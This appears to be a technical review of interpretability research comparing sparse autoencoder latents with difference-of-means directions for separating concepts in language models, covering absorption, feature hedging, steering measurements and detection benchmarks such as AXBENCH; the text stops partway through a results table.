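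Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small, using autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger dictionaries each closely resembled several latents from a smaller one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first, which broke a latent for Einstein down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Splitting is fairly easy to repair with labels. Adding up the three blue latents gives a score that covers every blue thing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". A probe with two latents detected the letter much better than a probe with one.

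Absorption is harder to spot, because the general latent remains and seems to work. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one rare feature (the child) appear only when the common one (the parent) was present.

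After that change, the parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present, and the decoder column of the child's latent became a mixture of both features. This lowers the loss because the autoencoder can now perfectly reconstruct an input with both features using one active latent instead of two. With decoder columns of length one, the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, falls from 2 to about 1.4 on such inputs.

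On these numbers, the parent's latent fires on 20 of every 25 cases where the parent is present, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 and a d' of 2.8. The difference of means for the parent is the parent's direction plus 0.2 times the child's. Its score varies slightly with the child, but it separates the groups perfectly and has a d' of about 18. Here the sparse autoencoder widens the spread considerably, but the comparison favours the difference of means because the features are at right angles and there is no superposition to remove.

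Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. A latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B detected tokens that start with "S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder column had about a fifth of the "S" latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. The reconstruction therefore still contained the information. Summing the latents' contributions along that direction would have detected it, but checking the "S" latent alone would not.

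Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. First-letter latents in sparser autoencoders tended to miss many cases but produce few false positives, while those in denser ones tended to miss few cases but produce many false positives. Greater sparsity therefore reduces variation among the negatives but increases missed cases, and no setting eliminated both problems.

Evidence suggests that much larger dictionaries might bring general latents back. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a fixed set of basic features exists and prove that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their theory predicts that a parent lost at a middle size will return at a larger one. They tested this using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

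About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4K had matches in the dictionaries of all five larger sizes. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest with 65K or 131K latents, though for some parents it fell and then rose again as the number of latents grew. These results seem to conflict with the higher absorption in wider Gemma Scope autoencoders, but the theory applies only when sparsity is well chosen, and embeddings of whole texts may behave differently from the residual stream.

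Latents can also stop firing for reasons that toy models don't reproduce. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so putting "yellow" before "shovel" should add latents without removing any. In a toy model with 70 known features, wide enough autoencoders came close to this. But in language models, adding compatible adjectives switched off some of the latents that had been active on the noun. Whether a concept's latent fires may therefore depend on the surrounding words, which would widen the spread of its scores even without a hierarchy.

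### Merging correlated features

A latent that fires on every case can still mix in other features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this *feature hedging* when an autoencoder has too few latents for the features in the data. Squared error penalizes large mistakes heavily, so rebuilding several correlated features imperfectly gives a lower loss than rebuilding one perfectly and ignoring the rest.

The simplest demonstration uses a parent feature, a child feature that appears only with it, and a single latent. The loss has one minimum, which lies between the parent's direction and the sum of the parent and child directions. In the absorption experiment, the parent appears alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in another 5%. At these rates, if the encoder and decoder share one direction of length one, and there is no bias or sparsity penalty, the best direction is 0.97 times the parent's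 direction plus 0.23 times the child's.

The latent's value is then 0.97 when the parent appears alone and 1.20 when the child is also present, which gives a d' of about 16. The difference of means does slightly better, at 18, because it contains slightly less of the child. In this example, hedging reproduces the confounding that we hope an autoencoder will remove, but it does far less harm than absorption, which lowered d' to 2.8 at the same rates.

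When two features are anti-correlated, the encoder row for one acquires a negative component along the other, so the latent's value drops when the other feature is present. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the negative component doesn't make more latents active. In these experiments, a dictionary with one latent per feature recovered the true features despite the correlation.

An autoencoder with a full-sized dictionary can still mix features if it is too sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* tests toy features with correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 and finds that an autoencoder with too few active latents mixes them, adding positively correlated features and subtracting negatively correlated ones. This happened even when the features were at right angles, so superposition was not the cause. Letting the features overlap slightly made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

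Larger synthetic tests give similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 16,384 known features with random directions, many of them arranged in a hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* reports that stronger correlation between features raised the share of variance that autoencoders explained but slightly lowered the F1 of probes on their latents, so reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse.

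The benchmark's main scores compare decoder columns with the true directions and check whether latents fire when the true features do. Neither score measures how much a latent's value varies while it fires, so these scores would detect absorption more easily than mild hedging.

Matryoshka autoencoders, one response to absorption, train nested dictionaries together. A small set of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as does each larger set that includes it. The smallest set has too few latents to give every specific case its own, so its general latents can't leave those cases to specific ones and should miss fewer of them. But the smallest set also has far fewer latents than there are features, which leads to hedging. If absorption and hedging affect scores about as much as in the examples above, accepting more hedging to reduce absorption would help anyone who wants to separate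 groups, though the scores would still include contributions from correlated features.

### Concepts that are not single directions

So far, each concept has had its own direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study concepts that lack one. They show that the form of the encoder determines where in activation space a latent can fire, and therefore which concepts it can isolate. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point.

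| Autoencoder | Where a latent fires | Can isolate concepts that no flat boundary separates | Adapts to concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | Within a range of angles | To some extent | No |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Yes | Yes |

Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on clusters of points in two dimensions. A flat boundary could not separate the clusters nearer the origin from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but stayed below about 0.5 on one that it could not. SpaDE reached 1 on both. A difference-of-means score with a cutoff also gives a flat boundary, so ReLU and JumpReLU latents have no advantage over it on concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate.

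In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. The concepts in both tests were mutually exclusive, unlike sport and money. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE can produce latents that are too specialized.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a single ReLU latent can separate activations with a concept from those without it. The latent can do this without error only if the smallest convex region containing all the activations with the concept doesn't meet the smallest one containing all the others, even at a boundary. Requiring several latents to fire together can isolate more concepts, but it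 still fails if an activation without the concept lies inside the concept's own convex region. Splitting a concept into more latents therefore doesn't always solve the problem. The theorems also cover only whether suitable latents can exist, and training may not find them.

Some concepts form curves or surfaces. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in some models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an autoencoder can represent such a shape. A few latents can span the space that contains it and all fire for every point, or many latents can each cover a small patch of it.

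One experiment used mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents were best at capturing a shape with a few latents when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer active latents, the shapes were split across unrelated groups of latents. With more, many redundant latents fired for each point and became less specific.

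Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder, including Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the types, reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so fired on one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

With patches like these, a single latent can be a very poor score for the whole concept. If "mentions a day of the week" has one latent per day and the days are equally common, each latent fires on a seventh of the positive examples and has an AUROC of at most about 0.57, even if it detects its own day perfectly. The difference of means may avoid this problem. If all seven days are offset from other text in a shared direction perpendicular to their circle, averaging over the days cancels the circle and keeps the offset, so all seven would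 get the same score.

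## Measured projections onto difference-of-means directions

### Braun's measurements

The examples so far used invented features, so they don't show how wide the groups are in real models. The most detailed measurements come from Braun's thesis and the related workshop paper by Braun and colleagues. Both use Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset tests for one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. Neither study uses sparse autoencoders, so they cover only the difference-of-means side of the comparison. Their concepts are also answers in a fixed format rather than topics of articles.

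Braun gives the model each question twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the other answer. Each time, Braun records the residual stream at the answer token after layer 13 of 32, which gives a pair of activations with 4,096 dimensions each. The average difference within pairs is the difference of means, δ. Braun then projects every activation onto the line through the two group means and rescales the result as described earlier, so that the means sit at 1 and −1:

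κ = 2 δ·(h − μ) / ‖δ‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the means. The pooled standard deviation of κ is then 2/d'.

Both groups contain the same questions, so the subject of a question contributes nothing to δ. It can still increase the spread of projections within each group if its direction overlaps with δ. The d' values are somewhat too high because Braun computes them on the same examples as δ.

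### Tight and overlapping groups

The spread differs greatly between behaviours. To see whether this matters, Braun steers the model by adding δ to its activations and measures how far its preference shifts towards the matching answer. In the datasets where steering works best, the scores cluster tightly around 1 and −1 and the groups don't overlap. In the nine datasets where it works worst, the groups overlap and have larger variance.

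Across all 36 datasets, a higher d' has a statistically significant rank correlation with a larger average steering effect and with fewer questions on which steering backfires. Steering backfires on about a third of all questions, with rates from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. Braun attributes the pattern to adding a constant vector, which can move most of a tight group across the boundary but misplaces much of a wide one. The evidence is correlational, so a third factor could affect both the spread and the steering.

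Braun also compares δ with the individual differences within pairs. These differences are on average about twice as long as δ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Their components along δ must average to the length of δ, so a typical difference makes an angle of roughly 60 degrees with δ in the most steerable datasets and more than 75 degrees in the least steerable. In the least steerable datasets, most of what distinguishes the two answers to a question therefore lies outside the average direction.

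### Linear discriminant and logistic regression directions

For each dataset, Braun also fitted a linear discriminant and a logistic regression classifier to 500 matching and 500 non-matching activations. Even in the nine least steerable datasets, the two groups of activations showed no meaningful overlap along the logistic regression direction, although they did overlap along the linear discriminant.

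Braun projected the same activations that had determined the directions, so this result doesn't establish that a better direction removes most of the spread. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, some linear score will almost always equal exactly 1 for every matching answer and −1 for every other answer, even if the labels are random. It is unknown whether either direction narrows the groups on new questions.

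The d' values along the linear discriminant did not correlate significantly with those along the difference of means. Braun takes this as a sign that the groups have a complex shape, but overfitting could also explain it.

### Steering effects and the answer format

An earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), found that steering effects vary widely between questions. It tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The effects formed a single cluster in some datasets and two in others. Sometimes one of the two clusters was negative, meaning that steering moved the model's answers to those questions in the opposite direction to the one intended.

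Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomized whether the matching answer was A or B and, where relevant, Yes or No, so that the format would cancel out of the mean difference. Steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and which one depended on the dataset. The format explained much of the variance in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

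Steering effects can vary without projections being widely spread, but the format could affect both. Like word association in the true and false statements discussed earlier, the letter can cancel out of δ and still widen each group. The letter does so by splitting each group into two humps. Suppose κ has a standard deviation of 0.3 without the letter's effect, which gives a d' of 6.7. If the letter moves κ up or down by 0.5, d' falls to 3.4.

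### How much sampling error could explain

To test how many pairs are needed for a stable direction, Braun compared a reference direction computed from 500 pairs with directions computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Directions from less steerable datasets tended to converge more slowly.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which makes the agreement look better than it is. After correcting for this, the direction from a dataset that only just reaches 0.95 would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the direction from unlimited data. With 250 pairs, Braun's usual number, the cosine would be about 0.95.

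On new examples, the gap between the group means is proportional to this cosine, so for most datasets sampling error should reduce the gap by no more than about 5%. The effect of sampling error on the spread is harder to bound, because the error in δ tends to be largest along the directions in which pairs differ most, and scores along those directions also vary a lot.

The answer letter could make this a serious problem. Suppose the differences within pairs are four times as long as the true δ, and the letter accounts for all of the excess. In a random sample of 250 questions, the number of matching answers that are A typically differs from 125 by about 8, which leaves about 6% of the letter difference in the estimated δ. The estimate still has a cosine of 0.97 with the true direction, but the letter moves the scores enough to limit d' to about 2.

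A high cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that sampling error is harmless. If the error is spread over many directions instead, d' should fall by little more than the gap does. Using exactly equal numbers of A and B among the matching answers would remove the problem with the answer letters.

### Measurements on newer models

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measured d' for five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, with 300 training questions per behaviour. At the best of 22 layers, d' was roughly 5 to 10 for preferring immediate rewards, accepting changes to the model's goals, and hallucinating. It was 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On Braun's scale, the standard deviation is 0.2 to 0.4 for the first three behaviours and 0.8 to 1.2 for the other two.

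These values also come from the training data, so they are inflated. The inflation is probably modest, because the low values are well below the d' of about 5 that the pure noise in the earlier example would give at this sample size.

Hundia and colleagues then steered the models on 50 test questions per behaviour. They ran each completed answer through the model again without steering and checked whether the sign of κ matched the answer. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high d', but only −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy.

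Two equal-sized Gaussian groups with a d' of 1.7 to 2.5 should give a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8, so the training values may have overstated the separation for these two behaviours. Steering also makes one answer more common than the other, which lowers the coefficient. With only 50 questions, the estimate is rough.

With free-text responses, agreement varied widely across behaviours, models and the tokens chosen for the projection. Free-text responses are more like sport articles than multiple-choice questions are, so the tight groups in multiple-choice data may be an unusually favourable case.

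The spread also doesn't seem to be fixed for a given behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the steering effects for preferring immediate rewards split into two clusters, yet this behaviour has a high d' in the newer models. Different models, layers or dataset versions could explain the difference.

Zhang and Rayz (2026), in *From Execution to Education*, compared a general and a coding version of Qwen3-Next, which share an architecture. They collected activations from instructions to make a programming task harder and instructions to make it easier, then projected them onto the difference between the two groups' means. The groups overlapped more in the coding version, which suggests that training affects the spread. Their separability ratio peaks at 0.03, but they compute it before projecting, so it isn't comparable with d'.

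Other recent studies relate separation to steering without measuring d'. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the group means by the total within-group variance over all dimensions. Within each model, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the effect of steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested the size of the mean difference without dividing by the spread, and found no meaningful relationship with steering success across 50 behaviours. The two studies also measured steering success differently, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the spread matters.

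### Does a wide spread imply superposition?

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what affects their ratio by creating artificial activations with a target feature and 20 to 120 other active features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the target's true direction. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with the maximum overlap between their directions.

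The last result is little evidence that overlap doesn't widen the groups, because the ratio would hardly change if it did. An independent feature adds the same amount to the total variance whichever way its direction points, and interference appears only in the variance along δ.

The earlier estimate of interference implies that random overlaps between equally strong features would limit d' to 2 in 4,096 dimensions only if about 1,000 features were active at the answer token. That seems like a lot, but about 110 would be enough if the other features were three times as strong as the behaviour. Random interference could therefore explain why projections vary widely within each group when a behaviour is weakly represented. By itself, it would explain a d' of 2 for one behaviour and 10 for another in the same model only if the model represented the second about five times as strongly.

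Wrong labels could have the same effect. A language model wrote the questions in these datasets, and some labels are probably wrong. If correct labels would give a d' of 5, swapping the labels in 5% of the pairs would lower it to 3.0, and swapping them in 10% would lower it to 2.2. The mislabelled answers lie near the other group's mean, so even a few add a lot of variance.

The behaviour may also vary in strength, just as some articles are more about sport than others. For example, choosing 10 dollars now over 100 dollars next week is more short-sighted than choosing 1 dollar now over 2 dollars next week. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some datasets may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately.

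Braun favours a different explanation, that the model doesn't represent some behaviours linearly, so no single direction can describe them well. The main evidence is an experiment with seven prompt formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples. The resulting directions differed greatly, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but steering tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets whichever format was used. Braun concludes that better training data would not solve the problem.

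However, all seven formats used the same underlying questions and labels, so wrong labels or mixed behaviours would have affected every format. Braun and colleagues are more cautious and allow that the training data may fail to produce a consistent direction. The poor agreement between pairs doesn't rule out a linear representation of the behaviour, since a strong effect of the answer letter would cause poor agreement even if the representation were perfectly linear.

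A sparse autoencoder latent might respond to the behaviour while ignoring the answer letter and other overlapping features, which would narrow the spread of scores within each group. Wrong labels and real differences in the behaviour's strength would still spread out the latent's scores, however well the autoencoder separated the features.

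## Measured activation distributions of sparse autoencoder latents

The previous section's measurements cover only difference-of-means scores. The closest published counterpart for latents is *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025). It measures how much the values of individual coordinates of a model's activations, and of individual latents of its sparse autoencoders, differ between concepts.

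The experiments used Gemma-2-2B with four Gemma Scope autoencoders, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with one Llama Scope autoencoder. Three of the five datasets label whole texts: AG News (four news topics, including sport), DBpedia (14 classes) and Emotions. The other two label words by part of speech or named-entity type.

Fereidouni and colleagues first measured overlap between concepts. For each concept, they listed the 80 units (coordinates or latents) with the highest mean activation, then computed the share of listed units that appeared on every list. For parts of speech, this share was about 38% in Gemma itself and about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. But a unit that activates strongly on every text will be on every list, even if it activates much more strongly for nouns than for verbs, so they also compared the full distributions.

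### The separability score

Take one unit and k concepts, and let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activation on texts with concept i. Let M be the average of these k distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)

where H is the entropy in bits. If the concepts are equally common, this is the amount of information that one activation gives about which concept the text has. It is zero when all the distributions are the same, and log₂ k when none of them overlap. The unit's score is

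√(JSD / log₂ k)

which runs from 0 to 1. A layer's score is the average over all its units. For two concepts with Gaussian distributions of equal variance, a d' of 1 gives a score of 0.40 and a d' of 2 gives 0.70.

With more than two concepts, a unit can detect one concept perfectly and still score below 1. Suppose a unit's value is always 5 on sport articles and always 1 on the other three news topics. M then has the value 5 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits, and the separate distributions have zero entropy. The score is √(0.81/2) = 0.64. A unit with a different fixed value for each of the four topics would score 1. With the 14 classes of DBpedia, a perfect detector of one class would score 0.31.

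As an exception to the formula, Fereidouni and colleagues set a unit's score to 1 if all its activations belong to one concept. They presumably mean nonzero activations. If so, changing the sport detector's value on other topics from 1 to 0 would make its score jump from 0.64 to 1.

The scores are as follows.

| Units | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
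| Gemma, coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, 16k latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, 16k latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma, 65k latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| Gemma, 65k latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek, coordinates | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
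| DeepSeek, latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every autoencoder scores higher than its model on every dataset. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that autoencoders make concepts more separable, and that sparser autoencoders separate them more.

### How sparsity raises the score

Much of the difference could come from the exception. The two latents from the first section of this report illustrate this if the two concepts are sport and non-sport articles. Neither latent fires on non-sport articles. One fires on 60% of sport articles, while the other fires on only 2% and is almost useless as a detector of sport. If we count the zeros as activations, the formula gives them scores of 0.63 and 0.10, whereas the exception gives both a score of 1.

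A latent that fires on only one text also scores 1, whatever the text is about. With four equally common topics, a latent that fires on two random texts has a one-in-four chance of scoring 1. On AG News, the whole gain in the table would be explained if 45% of the latents in the sparser 16k autoencoder, and 54% in the sparser 65k one, fired on a single topic and the rest scored no better than Gemma's coordinates. On Emotions, 16% and 18% would be enough. Fereidouni and colleagues don't report the actual shares.

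Rare firing can also raise the score without the exception. If the distributions leave out zeros, a latent that fires on a few dozen texts provides only a handful of values per topic, and small samples tend to differ even when they come from the same distribution. A coordinate of the model, by contrast, has a value for every text, and AG News has 120,000 training examples.

The table fits this explanation. Of the four Gemma autoencoders, the one with the smallest share of active latents (93 of about 65,000, or 0.14%) scores highest on all five datasets, and the one with the largest share (285 of about 16,000, or 1.7%) scores lowest. We would see the same pattern if sparser autoencoders actually separated concepts better.

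The paper's appendix lacks two controls that could distinguish these explanations. Shuffling the labels would show how high the scores get by chance, and a dictionary of random directions with the same sparsity would show how much sparsity contributes by itself.

### Coordinates are a weak baseline

Fereidouni and colleagues also don't test a difference of means. They use single coordinates as their baseline, and there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to match concepts.

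Projecting onto the difference of means combines weak evidence from many coordinates. If 100 coordinates have independent noise of equal variance and each has a d' of 0.3, the projection has a d' of 3. Groups can therefore be tight along the difference of means even when single coordinates have low scores.

Averaging over all units is also a problem because we would use the best latent to detect sport, so how well the other 16,000 separate the topics doesn't matter. The paper plots selected coordinates and latents, and in both cases some separate the topics clearly while others show complete overlap. It gives no scores for the best units.

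Even for one unit, we can't tell from the score whether the groups became narrower, because it can also rise when the means move apart or when one group becomes wider than the other. A unit with the same mean in two groups but different variances has a d' of zero and a score above zero.

### Evidence from removing concepts

A separate experiment suggests that the gain isn't only an artefact. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the models fail on one concept while still recognizing the others. Their own method weakens an activation in proportion to how typical it is of the target concept. They measured success as the drop in accuracy on that concept minus the average drop on the others.

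In Gemma, this method worked better on latents than on coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. On AG News, the net drop was 0.35 with coordinates and 0.60 with the sparser 65k autoencoder. Latents that fire on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts were excluded, so very rare latents can't explain this result. Across both models, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with the average net drop for methods that only partly suppress units.

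These interventions act on many units at once, though, so they don't show that any single latent has a narrow spread. They also take place after the model's last layer, at the token where it outputs the label. If the activation distributions were measured at the same place, a "sport" latent there might indicate that the model is about to write "Sports", which is probably easier to detect than an article's topic would be halfway through the network.

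### Secondary topics still move latents

In an appendix, Fereidouni and colleagues look at six AG News articles that mix two topics, using three units that separate the topics well: a coordinate of Gemma and one latent from each width of autoencoder. One article, about a Microsoft contract with the US Air Force, is labelled "Business" but is also about technology. On all three units, the article's value lies within the business distribution but towards the technology one. They report the same kind of shift for the other five articles.

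If this is typical, latents have some of the same problem as the difference of means, because other topics in an article change its score. The 65k latent's values are 45, 62 and 79 for the three business articles, 50 and 54 for the two sport articles, and 62 for the world news article, so the business articles span the whole range of the others. Gemma's coordinate happens to put the six in order, with world news lowest, then business, then sport. These six articles were picked for being ambiguous, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they do show that a latent that separates topics well overall can still have a wide spread within one topic.

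### Coherence without labels

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a measure that needs no concept labels. They tested it only on vision and vision-language models, so their results are at best indirect evidence about text.

A latent is active on an image when its value is above its average in training. Each latent's score is the average overlap in active latents between pairs of images that activate it, calculated over up to 1,000 pairs. The overlap is the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. If two images each have 10 active latents and share 5, their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

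Within each autoencoder, latents with higher scores tended to fire on images whose embeddings varied less, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.94. This is the variance of the whole embedding, whereas we are interested in the variance of a single concept score.

The measure also uses only the images on which a latent fires, so images the latent misses don't lower its score. A latent that fires only on cricket would probably score higher than a general sport latent, because cricket matches have more in common with each other than sports in general do. Latents affected by absorption could score well for the same reason.

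### Concept directions learned from latents

We could also learn a direction from all the latents instead of looking for one good latent. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) did this in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* for two models that grade learners' spoken English. One model uses transcripts and the other also uses the audio, and neither is a generative language model. The concepts were properties of the speaker, such as gender or first language, and each direction came from a linear classifier rather than a difference of means.

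Many concepts were hard to recover from the models' own activations. For native speakers of Thai, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 50% (chance) in three of the four layers and 81.5% in the fourth. Labroo and colleagues say concepts were noticeably easier to recover from the latents, but they give no figures.

Overfitting could explain at least part of the gain. The accuracies for the models' own activations were measured on the training set of 1,657 speakers, and only the fourth layer has more dimensions (2,048) than speakers. As with Braun's classifiers, good separation in that layer may be due to overfitting, although the penalty on large weights limits this. The autoencoders for the two widest layers had 2,400 and 6,144 latents. If Labroo and colleagues also tested the latents on the training set, accuracy would probably improve somewhat even if the latents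 were no cleaner.

They then mapped the learned directions back into activation space through the decoder. The mapped directions usually aligned less closely with changes in the predicted grade, and the alignment fell most for native speakers of Dutch in a layer with 20 dimensions. This is possibly because the classifier's weights are suited to detecting a concept and decoder columns to writing it, and these directions can differ, as in the earlier example of sport and money.

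In text models, the method of Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a cleaned-up difference of means. It multiplies the selected latents by a factor m and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the reconstruction error. The new difference of means is therefore

δ + (m − 1) Σⱼ Δfⱼ dⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected latents, Δfⱼ is the difference in latent j's mean activation between the groups, and dⱼ is its decoder column. With m between 10 and 100, the second term can easily dominate. A baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses only the latents' mean differences. It keeps the largest positive and negative ones, sets the rest to zero, and builds a steering vector from what remains.

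Zhao and colleagues' change to the difference of means raised its steering success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points on six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. With 50 prompts per concept, a 2-point gain is one prompt. They also tried up to 35 combinations of their method's two extra settings. They don't report the spread of projections, so the new direction could steer better without narrowing the spread in either group.

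### The missing comparison, and d' for single latents

No research paper seems to report within-group variance or d' for both latents and difference-of-means scores on the same texts, although a blog or forum post may have done so. Braun reports d' for several directions but not for any latents. Pham and colleagues compare the separation of the groups before and after a random nonlinear transformation, and the same comparison could be made with an autoencoder's encoder instead.

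The closest measurements are d' values for latents alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that distinguish step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then computed Cohen's d, which equals d' in magnitude when the groups are the same size, and kept the 100 latents with the highest d.

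The average over these 100 latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9 to 3.0 on Braun's scale, where the group means are 1 and −1. Ma and colleagues used the same texts to choose the latents and to measure them, but this shouldn't inflate the averages much, because the top 100 of 16,384 latents would average only about 0.13 if there were no real difference between the groups.

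These distributions are wide, given how different the two kinds of text look. A few single latents do better, with much higher values than the rest. Hundia and colleagues found a d' of 5 to 10 for some behaviours, but the comparison is not fair because their figures come from multiple-choice answers and the best of many layers. Ma and colleagues do not report a difference-of-means result for their own texts, although they had already collected the activations needed to compute one.

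Inserting a few of the words or phrases that most activate a latent into web text significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the selected latents. For 248 of the others, a language model wrote text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning so that the latent nearly or completely stopped firing. Wording therefore affects latents a great deal. This widens the spread of activations on both web text and reasoning text, because some web texts happen to contain the activating words and some reasoning texts don't.

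Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty contributes to this. In their model, reasoning text has a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation of total size b spread evenly over n other directions. All the directions are at right angles and the autoencoder's dictionary is perfect. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, they prove that the share of the variation that survives in the latents is at most

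√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

If λ is a fifth of b, this bound is 48% for 100 directions, 5% for 400 and 0.3% for 900. The more ways there are to phrase a piece of reasoning, the less each phrasing contributes, until all fall below the threshold and only the cue remains.

In this model, a latent for the cue and a difference of means have the same spread if ordinary text contains neither the cue nor the variation. The variation averages to zero, so the difference of means points exactly along the cue. The variation is also at right angles to the cue, so it doesn't affect either score.

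## Detection benchmarks: which method separates labelled groups better

Without measurements of both methods' spreads on the same texts, the closest comparisons are tests of how well each method detects a concept, usually scored by AUROC. AUROC depends on the gap between the groups relative to their spread. A rise from 0.92 to 0.98 could mean that the spread fell by a third, that the gap grew by half, or that a latent missed fewer examples of the concept. Still, a latent whose scores vary much less than the difference-of-means scores should usually have a higher AUROC, unless the groups are already almost perfectly separated.

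### AXBENCH

The most relevant benchmark is *AXBENCH*. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training passages, half with the concept and half without, and about 72 test passages. The test passages included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For the concept of sport, a hard negative might mention a sales pitch. The training passages had no hard negatives, so a difference of means could easily pick up the word "pitch" along with sport.

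Each concept came from an automatically generated description of a Gemma Scope latent on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. Wu and colleagues tested the described latent and, separately, the latent with the highest AUROC on the training passages. The table gives the mean AUROC on test passages for these two methods and three others.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | d' implied by the average |
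|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 2.2 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 2.2 |
| Latent chosen with training data | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 | 2.0 |
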